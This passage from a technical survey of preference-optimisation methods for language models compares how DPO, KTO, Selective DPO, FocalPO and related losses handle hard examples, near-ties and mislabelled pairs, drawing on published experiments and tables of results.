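A label flipped at random should be hard to learn because it contradicts the correct labels on similar examples. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the prompt asked for only a single category number. The preferred answer gave the right number, then added a long list of unrelated problems, many with wrong solutions. A model trained with the paper's method assigned this label about a 3.7% probability of being correct. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) use a related signal, the reward margin, to sort pairs into correct, flipped and tied ones during training.

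Gao and colleagues show how this can happen with examples from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset with a reputation for quality. In the three easiest pairs, the preferred answer is plain and the rejected one is an excited ramble full of giggling and bouncing. In one of the three hardest pairs, the preferred answer is a similar ramble and the rejected one is a simple "Yes". A model that has learned from the rest of the data to avoid rambling will struggle to learn the opposite from this pair.

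Gao and colleagues also looked at three pairs about 60% of the way up the difficulty ranking, around where adding harder data began to make the model worse. All three were labelled correctly. They involved adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one, making a logical inference, and translating Japanese into Filipino. Difficulty therefore seems to be better evidence of a wrong label among the hardest pairs than in the middle of the ranking, though three examples at each point are too few to show how common wrong labels are at either.

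Some wrong labels are also easy to learn. If annotators consistently prefer fluent answers with false details, a model can learn the pattern early. Ghafouri and colleagues found a one-directional lean in PluriHarms, where less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than more consistent ones. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The lower ratings are not necessarily wrong, but if they are, a model could learn this leniency like any other preference, and there would be no reason for KTO to skip it.

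### Removing the pairs that models learn late

The most direct evidence on hard examples comes from Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues built after finding that the order in which pairs were learned was much the same across models and training subsets. They call a pair hard if it is learned late. Tracking when every pair is learned would take too much computation, so they ranked pairs by held-out loss instead. They split the training data in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. This ranking had a correlation above 0.92 with the learning order for all four models tested.

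They then compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easiest to hardest, and on only the easiest pairs in random order. Across four models and two datasets, performance declined when training reached the hardest pairs. Leaving those pairs out gave most of the benefit, and the order of the remaining pairs made little difference.

The full method trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

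| Method | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-corrected | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| KTO | 9.1% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues report a 9–16% improvement over DPO, measured in percentage points of raw win rate. After correction for length, the gains are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, so part of the raw gain comes from longer answers. The comparison also somewhat favours Selective DPO, because the DPO and KTO scores come from an earlier paper and the team chose to keep 50% of the data after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge.

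Selective DPO can also lower performance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral scored 30.4 after ordinary DPO but 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6. Gao and colleagues say that some correct answers lost marks for being in the wrong format, but also that the missing hard pairs included much of the maths. Those pairs were therefore not all noise, which supports the warning about KTO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult data. It looks at a separate group, pairs with small score gaps, and treats them as informative when training handles them properly.

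### Wrong labels or too little capacity

Gao and colleagues think that the hardest pairs do harm mainly because they exceed the model's capacity. To test whether mislabelling was the cause instead, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still declined when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the primary cause.

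The test can rule out only a very high error rate, because reversing every label in a group corrects the wrong labels but also makes the right ones wrong. The table shows the effect on the whole dataset, assuming that all the labels on the easier 60% of examples are correct.

| Share of the hardest 40% with wrong labels | Wrong labels in the dataset before the flip | Wrong labels after the flip |
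|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 36% |
| 30% | 12% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 28% | 12% |
| 90% | 36% | 4% |

If 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, flipping all their labels would more than double the number of wrong ones. Training would still go badly, even if the original errors had caused all the harm. The result counts against the idea that nearly all the hard pairs have reversed labels, but it is compatible with a mixture of wrong and right ones. Flipping would also not help with near-ties, because their labels are arbitrary either way. The test used only one model and the cleaner of the two datasets. The drop from hard pairs was larger on the other dataset, UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs.

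Flipping only suspect labels is a more precise test. In the first table, this raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. A reward model chose which labels to flip, so the result depends on how many errors it caught. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that removing disputed pairs helped fairly consistently. Both results would make sense if many disputed pairs are close to a tie, because removing such a pair eliminates an arbitrary signal, while flipping it only reverses that signal. But the two experiments used different reward models and training setups, so this is only a possibility.

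The results across model sizes are better evidence for the capacity explanation. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, starting with the easiest pairs. A curve fitted to ten runs per size peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The same labels are wrong for every model size, so errors alone cannot easily explain why the largest model benefited from pairs that made the smallest one worse. A larger model might tolerate some wrong labels, but it could only gain from the harder pairs if enough of them were labelled correctly. The hardest 19% of the pairs hurt even the largest model, and the printed examples suggest that wrong labels are most common there.

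### Whether skipping explains KTO's results

KTO does not skip most of the pairs that Selective DPO removes. The reward margin of a late-learned pair may stay close to zero. KTO gives the most weight to answers whose rewards are near its reference point, and almost none to those whose rewards are far from it in either direction. The gains from Selective DPO are therefore not evidence that KTO's weighting works.

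DPO does fit some noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the training labels reduced DPO's preference accuracy from 63.63% to 55.23%. *ROPO* (2024) proves that random flips pull the preference probabilities in DPO's ideal solution towards 50%, by an amount proportional to the flip rate. For example, if 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 90% becomes 74%. But these results do not establish whether skipping hard examples would protect KTO from noise.

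The closest evidence is an ablation in which Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's loss of 1 − σ(m) with −log σ(m), which keeps a high weight on answers far on the wrong side of the reference point. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table includes some of their other changes for comparison.

| Version | BBH (hard reasoning) | GSM8K (school maths) |
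|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO, β = 0.1 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Logarithmic loss | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Same weight for every example | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| Weight on desirable answers doubled | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Weight on desirable answers halved | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 51.8 | 45.0 |
| β = 0.01 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |

The logarithmic version scored 9.4 points lower than standard KTO on BBH and 11.0 points lower on GSM8K, as one would expect if skipping hard examples had protected the model from wrong labels. But doubling the weight on desirable answers, a change unrelated to skipping hard examples, lowered the same scores by 7.3 and 10.5 points, so these scores are evidently sensitive to the balance of training in general. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, the logarithmic version scored higher than standard KTO, at 36.6 against 31.2.

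The results for β also fit poorly with an explanation based on noise. At β = 0.01, a given change in log-probability produces a tenth of the margin it does at β = 0.1, so KTO should skip far fewer examples. Yet the GSM8K score rose slightly, to 54.0, at β = 0.01 and fell to 45.0 at β = 0.5, where KTO should skip more. This is not a clean test, because β also affects how far the model moves from its reference.

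Selective DPO gives another reason to doubt that KTO's maths score came from removing noise. Both methods were trained on UltraFeedback, and they appear to have started from the same fine-tuned Mistral model. Dropping the hardest half of the data for Selective DPO halved the GSM8K score, while KTO's loss, which skips hard answers, was associated with a higher score. These results don't contradict each other, because dropping half the data is a much blunter change than using KTO's loss.

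KTO's advantage over DPO on this dataset is inconsistent. Ethayarajh and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 12.5% for KTO and 7.8% for DPO, but Gao and colleagues quote scores on which KTO does worse than DPO. When Cho and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and ran seven tests on each, a paired version of KTO beat DPO in 11 of the 21 comparisons. All these runs used much the same data, so label noise alone cannot decide which method wins. A direct test would flip known shares of the labels and check whether the gap between KTO's ordinary and logarithmic losses grows with the flip rate.

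### When labels contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for KTO when labels on the same two answers contradict each other. In their Theorem 4.3, A is the preferred answer in a majority share s of the labels and B in the rest. The optimal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (s/(1 − s))^(1/β), by the formula that Chen and colleagues used for their idealised rankings.

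If 60% of the labels rank A above B and β is 0.1, this factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model is more than about 58 times as likely to write B as A, the optimal DPO model will still write B more often, even though most labels rank A higher. The table gives this threshold for other levels of agreement.

| Share of labels preferring A | Threshold at β = 0.1 | Threshold at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
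| 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 75% | about 59,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 81 to 1 |

A ratio of 58 to 1 is a difference of only about 4 units of log-probability. Over a 300-token answer, this is an average difference of 1.4% in each token's probability, so a reference model could easily favour the minority answer this strongly.

KTO behaves differently because its loss treats opposite marks symmetrically. Suppose that desirable and undesirable answers count equally, with λ_D and λ_U both at 1. If an answer has a loss of L when marked desirable, it has a loss of 1 − L when marked undesirable. Write u(A) and u(B) for the two answers' implicit rewards minus the reference point. With 60% of the labels preferring A, the total loss for the prompt is

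KTO loss = 1 − 0.2σ(u(A)) + 0.2σ(u(B))

Raising A and lowering B always reduces this loss, whichever answer the reference model prefers. The optimal KTO model therefore always writes A. At 51% agreement, the 0.2 becomes 0.02, but the optimum stays the same.

The same symmetry gives some protection against random flips. If a share η of the marks is wrong, the average loss on an answer becomes

(1 − η) × L + η × (1 − L) = (1 − 2η) × L + η

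As long as η is below one half, this has the same minimum as L. With 20% of the marks flipped, the average push is 60% as strong but still in the right direction. Opposite marks on an answer cancel at every margin, including zero, where KTO's weight is largest, so this protection does not depend on skipping hard examples. It doesn't guarantee good training, however. The version of KTO that weighted every example equally has the same cancellation, and its BBH score collapsed to 6.1.

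The theorem assumes that both labels appear for the same pair, but most datasets keep only one. If that label is wrong, only correct labels on similar prompts can offset it. The theorem also describes an optimum that training may never reach. With a 60–40 split, the net push towards A is a fifth as strong as it would be with unanimous labels, and it fades as the rewards move away from the reference point.

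DPO penalises moving away from the reference model, so a slim majority justifies only a limited shift. Its result is therefore not necessarily a failure to handle noise. KTO's optimum moves all the way to the majority answer, however slim the majority. That helps if the minority labels are mistakes, but most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined involved taste or an unclear prompt. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% a detailed one, the optimal KTO model gives everyone the short answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that widespread use of such models could make people's preferences more alike.

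## Whether training on hard negatives helps or harms

On chat data, researchers have improved models mostly by removing hard pairs, as Selective DPO does, or giving them less weight, while on maths and multiple-choice questions they have done so by training on wrong answers that look nearly right. Much of the conflict between these results can be explained by differences in what each experiment counted as hard and how it established which answer was worse, but a study of charts does not fit that explanation.

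### Giving misranked pairs less weight

*FocalPO* changes DPO's loss so that pairs with a negative reward margin count for less. The idea comes from focal loss, a method in image recognition that shrinks the loss on easy examples. FocalPO shrinks the loss on hard ones instead. With p = σ(m), the modelled chance that the preferred answer wins,

FocalPO loss = −p^γ × log p

The constant γ sets the strength of the change, and γ = 0 gives ordinary DPO. Differentiating the loss gives the weight:

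FocalPO weight = p^γ × (1 − p) × (1 + γ log p)

*FocalPO* describes this weight as a bell-shaped curve that peaks near a margin of zero. But at γ = 0.05, the value in its main experiments, the formula puts the peak at a margin of about −2.2. The last column of the table shows a second version, which multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ to emphasise misranked pairs.

| Margin | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Opposite version, γ = 1 |
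|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.52 | 1.01 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |

FocalPO reduces DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs but does not reverse it. It gives a pair with a margin of −2 six times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, compared with 7.4 times in DPO. The reduction is slight in practice. The Mistral runs used a β of 0.01, so a margin reaches −2 only when the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has moved 200 units in the wrong direction. Between margins of −1 and 1, FocalPO's weight is only 3–13% lower than DPO's.

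*FocalPO* compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on its own answers as judged by a reward model, and on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback. It tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. In Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model and test | FocalPO | DPO | SimPO | KTO |
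|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 49.8 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 54.7 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 33.1 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 34.6 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 11.7 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.1 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 12.3 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 22.5 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 17.1 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 8.8 |

FocalPO beat DPO on every measure, but only its length-corrected gain on Llama, 6.5 points, is large. It leads SimPO by one point on the length-corrected scores, and SimPO has the higher raw win rate on Mistral. KTO's weight does peak at a margin of zero, yet KTO scored far below DPO. That result makes it harder to attribute FocalPO's gain to the shape of its weighting curve, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

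The opposite version did worse than DPO, which *FocalPO* takes as evidence that models should concentrate on pairs they already rank correctly. But the experiment cannot show which direction is better, because it compares a drastic change in one direction with a slight change in the other. With γ = 1, a pair at a margin of −2 gets 36 times the weight of a pair at 2 in the opposite version, and training almost stops on pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

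FocalPO also does not single out the pairs that Chen and colleagues found DPO rarely corrects, because its weight depends on the reward margin, not on which answer the model assigns a higher probability.

### Pairs with nearly equal scores

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* defines difficulty by the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers. It split UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap narrowed.

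The paper's method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then applies supervised fine-tuning to the preferred answers in the remaining 7,387 pairs. It does not use the rejected answers in these pairs, where the negatives are most doubtful.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | Length-corrected | Raw |
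|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Selective DPO | 8.85% | 30.43% |
| MixDPO, imitating preferred answers where the gap is below 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| MixDPO, threshold of 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, threshold of 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% |
| Imitating the preferred answers in all pairs | 0.27% | 1.74% |

MixDPO's gain over DPO is well outside the standard errors of 0.9 to 1.3 points, but it is less secure than this suggests. The gap between the raw and length-corrected scores suggests that the model's answers had become very long. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO won fewer comparisons than DPO (16.6% versus 20.4%). *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also tried several learning rates for MixDPO, while most of its baselines were models that another team had released. The improvement on Mistral-7B was smaller, from 5.14% to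 7.67% after length correction.

The last three rows show that the other negatives are useful. Raising the threshold to 1.5 moves about half the dataset from DPO to imitation, and the raw win rate falls sharply. Imitating every preferred answer leaves the model worse than it was at the start. Dropping the rejected answer therefore helps only for pairs with the narrowest gaps, about a tenth of the data.

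Another test used DPO on the hardest tenth of the pairs and imitation on the next hardest tenth. The amount of each kind of training stayed the same, but the corrected win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%. This fits the claim that the narrowest gaps suit imitation better than DPO. But the win rate could also have fallen because the next hardest tenth contained negatives worth learning from, as the result for a threshold of 1 suggests.

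The paper attributes the damage to likelihood displacement, but its own comparisons provide little support for this. It tested four methods meant to prevent displacement (Cal-DPO, DPOP, an added likelihood term and filtering by CHES), and each scored below plain DPO. Unless poor settings lowered those scores, something else about small-gap pairs must be causing much of the harm.

### Near-misses on multiple-choice questions

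The case for hard negatives starts with a very different kind of experiment. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, wanted to vary the numbers of right and wrong answers independently, which DPO's pairs do not allow. They trained two copies of the same model, one to imitate right answers and the other to imitate wrong ones. To answer a question, they scored each option by

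log-probability under the first copy − log-probability under the second copy

and chose the highest. They call the combination Likra, short for likelihood ratio.

The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. Mistral-7B chose the right option 60.0% of the time before training and 66.3% after imitating the right answers. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised this to 81.2%. The same two steps raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 52.2% to 54.9% and then 73.2%. On HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, they raised Mistral from 83.2% to 84.7% and then 96.3%.

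Most of the gain on ARC-Challenge came within the first few hundred wrong answers. Increasing their number from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the right answers added less than one on average. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a negative example can be ten times as useful as a positive one during this phase. The learning curve was similar when they skipped training on right answers and compared the second copy with the untrained model.

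They then varied the plausibility of the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near-miss was "salt water", another option from the same question. An irrelevant answer came from a different science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from another test. Near-misses worked best, but even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than it was after training on right answers alone.

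This last result suggests that some of the gain has little to do with learning from mistakes. The score from a copy trained on unrelated text still reflects how common a phrase is in general, so subtracting it probably removes some of the model's bias towards common wording. The near-misses add another 11 points, and Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers could not have taught the model the missing science. They think the model already had the knowledge but spread its probability over other plausible answers. The second copy may instead have learned what the wrong options in such tests tend to look like.

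Under either explanation, the tenfold figure can't be used to predict results with DPO. Likra trains a separate copy of the model to give wrong answers higher probability, then subtracts that copy's scores. It therefore never lowers an answer's probability in the model itself and cannot cause displacement. Likra also only chooses between given options, and a model can get better at ranking answers without getting better at writing them.

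### Plausible wrong solutions in mathematics

Three other studies used hard negatives to train models that write their own solutions. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, took the idea from search engines, which learn more from documents that look relevant but are not than from documents on another subject. They trained Mathstral-7B, a maths model, with three rounds of DPO on GSM8K. The preferred answer was always correct, and the rejected answer was one of four kinds:

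- an answer to an unrelated chat prompt
- an answer to a different maths problem
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at a temperature of 1
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at a temperature of 0.7

Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, so the model usually gives a higher probability to a mistake sampled at 0.7. Accuracy rose with each step down the list. The squeezing account predicts the same order, since lowering the probability of a likely answer concentrates less probability elsewhere. Jin and colleagues' result therefore does not show whether accuracy rose because the model learned more from likely mistakes or because training could lower their probability more safely.

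In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) selected near-misses from about 600,000 existing solutions. Their verifier combines a check of the final answer with measures of how well the steps follow from each other and match a reference solution. They used it to keep roughly 10,000 pairs with moderately flawed negatives and leave out hopeless ones. In one example, a buyer pays with a $20 note for goods that cost $12 before a discount. The rejected solution correctly works out the discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20.

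The baseline used random pairs of right and wrong solutions and the same number of training steps. All models had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on maths | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
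| The same, after fine-tuning on maths | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Lu and colleagues' method, which selects harder negatives, consistently outperformed training on random pairs, by 1.6 to 3.0 points, several times the variation between runs. The method also gives some pairs more weight and removes pairs whose labels are misleading, such as a "correct" solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from hardness.

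In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) generated near-misses instead of searching for them. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5-7B model to give wrong answers. A wrong final answer earned a reward of 1, plus bonuses if a reward model and a judge rated the reasoning highly. A right answer earned only a small bonus for its reasoning, and an answer in the wrong format earned −1. The format penalty was necessary because the model could otherwise earn the reward for a wrong answer by leaving out its final answer.

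The generated wrong solutions are hard to tell from correct ones. In one case, the reward model scored the generated wrong solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. The ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, whereas the generated ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within otherwise coherent reasoning.

Di and colleagues used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO, which they applied to models already trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score across seven tests, five in maths and two in science.

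| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 2.03% over reinforcement learning alone, but its printed scores show gains of only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The gain over training on ordinary wrong answers is clearer, at 0.9 to 5.0 points, mainly because that training made all three models worse.

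### Whether the rejected answer is really worse

The chat and maths experiments differ in what they call hard, and also in how they establish that the rejected answer is worse.

| Study | What makes a negative hard | Who or what labels it | Effect of hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FocalPO* | Training has moved its pair the wrong way | GPT-4 or a reward model | Slightly better results with less weight on them |
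| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Its score is close to the preferred answer's | A language model's scores | Worse results under DPO |
| Hamdan and Yuret | It is a wrong option for the same question | Answer key | Largest gain |
| Jin and colleagues, maths | The model is likely to write it | Answer key | Largest gain |
| Lu and colleagues | It is nearly correct | Answer key and verifier | Gain over random pairs |
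| Di and colleagues | Its reasoning looks sound | Answer key | Gain over ordinary wrong answers |

A convincing near-miss in maths is still wrong, but the two answers in a small-gap pair from chat data may be equally good, in which case the label trains the model to avoid a good answer. The answers in such pairs are not usually near-copies of each other either. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used a text-comparison model to measure similarity and found that answers in small-gap pairs were less alike, on average, than those in wide-gap pairs, though it suggests that the comparison model may be at fault.

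The best test of this explanation comes from Di and colleagues, who removed parts of the generator's reward one at a time. For these runs they applied DPO to the original Qwen2.5-7B, without reinforcement learning first.

| Rejected answers | Maths average | Science average |
|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Plausible and wrong | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| Generator trained without the reward model's rating | 32.32 | 59.42 |
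| Generator trained without the requirement to be wrong | 26.99 | 49.76 |

When the generator is not required to be wrong, it can produce correct solutions, which DPO then trains the model to avoid. The maths average fell more than six points below its starting level. So plausible negatives helped when they were reliably wrong but did serious damage otherwise. Di and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected answers were correct, so we cannot tell how much mislabelling it takes to cancel the benefit.

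Jin and colleagues found a similar contrast between maths and chat. In their chat experiments, a reward model chose the preferred answer from the samples. Lowering the sampling temperature helped at first, as it had in maths. At temperatures below about 0.9 for Gemma-2-2B and 1 for Mistral-7B, performance fell because the preferred and rejected answers had become too alike to distinguish. In maths, negatives sampled at 0.7 worked best. The maths and chat experiments used different models, so their temperatures are not strictly comparable, but an answer key can still separate two similar solutions when a reward model cannot.

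Arbitrary preference labels can do harm, but they do not always do so. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used DPO on sets of 2,000 pairs in which a judge had given both answers exactly the same score, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either one. Llama-3-8B's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers were good and to 7.6% when both were poor. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively.

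Training on negatives can also do harm when the labels are reliable. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training on random pairs of right and wrong solutions lowered all three MATH scores. In Di and colleagues', training on ordinary wrong answers lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by more than four points. Both studies used an answer key to mark final answers, and in both, harder negatives worked better than easier ones.

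### Correct labels that taught the model little

In one study of charts, the hardest pairs still failed even though their labels were almost certainly right. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, started with about 10,000 charts and the code that draws them. For each chart, they had GPT-5 edit the code so that the same question about the chart would have a different answer. One edit lowered the top value on a vertical axis from 250 to 200.

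They apply DPO in two ways. The first shows the model the original chart and trains it to prefer "250" to "200". The second keeps the answer "250" fixed and trains the model to give it a higher probability with the original chart than with the edited one. The code determines the labels, and when people checked 100 of the edited charts, 98 passed.

Bao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate how similar the two charts in each pair looked. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, on different parts of the data. They tested it on CharXiv, which has 4,000 descriptive questions about basic features of scientific charts and 1,000 questions that require reasoning.

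| Training pairs | Descriptive | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.40 | 41.20 | 61.36 |
| All 10,000 | 73.08 | 43.20 | 67.10 |
| Least similar half | 75.65 | 43.70 | 69.26 |
| Most similar half | 66.42 | 43.30 | 61.80 |

Training on the most similar half of the pairs barely changed the overall score. Bao and colleagues call these pairs detrimental, but that is true only relative to the other half or when the two halves are mixed. The difference between the halves comes entirely from the descriptive questions, as both improved reasoning by nearly the same amount.

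Wrong labels or near-ties cannot explain this, because each question has one right answer, which the code determines. More likely, the model could not detect what made the answer right. Bao and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images and trained only the language part. If the frozen part represents two charts almost identically, the language part has no basis for choosing "250" over "200", and a correct label is then little more useful than a random one. The upward and downward updates would also nearly cancel when the loss compares the same answer across two such charts.

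Bao and colleagues did not test this explanation by also training the image part of the model, and it may be incomplete. They had instructed GPT-5 to make changes that people would notice. One pair with a similarity of 93 differed by a single word in the legend, "Optimal" instead of "Critical", which a model of this kind should usually be able to read.

Still, the chart result adds a second condition to the explanation based on labels. A hard negative has to be wrong, and the model has to be able to detect the error. Hamdan and Yuret's near-misses would meet both conditions if, as they argue, the model already had the relevant knowledge. The second condition also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit from harder pairs, since larger models can make finer distinctions.

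Bao and colleagues trained a model first on the least similar half of the pairs and then, at a lower learning rate, on the most similar half, which contained the hard pairs. The overall score was 69.04, compared with 69.26 for the first stage alone. Training in this order and at a lower learning rate avoided the harm caused by mixing the two halves, but the model gained nothing from the additional 5,000 correctly labelled pairs.

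Making the charts look more different did not help either. In another version of the data, GPT-5 also changed colours and values that were irrelevant to the question. Training on the least similar half of those pairs lowered the descriptive score to 64.60 and the reasoning score to 38.90, both below the untrained model's. Much of the visible difference in these pairs did not affect the answer, so the model could easily learn to tell the charts apart without learning to read them.

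## Losses built for mislabelled preference pairs

When a pair's label is flipped, DPO trains the model to prefer the worse answer, and the update gets stronger as the model learns the true preference from correctly labelled pairs. At a margin of −2, DPO gives the flipped pair a weight of 0.88. A correctly labelled hard negative can have the same margin and so get the same weight. A loss that limits the damage from flips by down-weighting such pairs will therefore also down-weight some negatives that the model needs to learn from.

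### Correcting for an overall flip rate

The two basic corrections assume that every label has the same chance, ε, of being wrong. The DPO loss on a pair with margin m is L(m) = −log σ(m), so L(−m) is the loss with the labels swapped. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, adds a share of the swapped loss. Eric Mitchell proposed it in 2023.

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m)

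Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, subtracts the swapped loss and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Differentiating these gives the weights that Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use to compare the two methods:

cDPO weight = σ(−m) − ε

rDPO weight = σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

The names cDPO and rDPO don't always refer to the same losses across papers. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, print the cDPO loss with a minus sign, which would make it robust DPO times a constant. Cho and colleagues use "rDPO" for a method that corrects for answer length.

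Suppose ε is 0.2 and a pair has reached a margin of 2. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12. Label smoothing gives it a weight of −0.08, which pushes the margin back towards 1.39, where the modelled chance that the label is right is 80%. Robust DPO gives it a weight of 0.45, and this weight never drops below 0.33 however large the margin becomes.

Robust DPO's extra push makes up for the flips on average. Suppose a dataset has ten copies of a comparison in which A is clearly better, two of them with swapped labels, and the model's margin in favour of A is 2. Each of the eight correct copies pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.45. The two swapped copies have margins of −2, so each pushes it down with a weight of 1.21. The net push is 0.12 per copy, the same as DPO's on clean labels. Plain DPO would settle at a margin of 1.39 on these ten copies. Label smoothing limits the margin the model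 learns from any label, but it does not undo random flips. It would settle at 0.75, because it adds its own 20% of swapped loss to the flips already in the data.

Most datasets have only one copy of each comparison. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can keep lowering robust DPO's loss indefinitely by widening every margin, including those of the swapped pairs. This affects how far the probability of rejected answers falls. With β = 0.1, label smoothing at ε = 0.2 stops widening the gap between two answers once it has moved by 13.9 units of log-probability. At the same ε, robust DPO keeps widening the gap with a gradient weight of at least a third of standard DPO's maximum, much like the gradient ascent used in unlearning. This minimum weight grows with the assumed noise, from 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% to 0.75 at 30%.

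Experiments have produced conflicting results on which correction works better. Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback pairs with clear score gaps and chose which labels to flip based on features such as answer length. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped labels at random in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes. The table gives win rates in per cent. The first three rows compare each model with its fine-tuned starting point, and the last three compare it with a model trained by DPO on clean labels.

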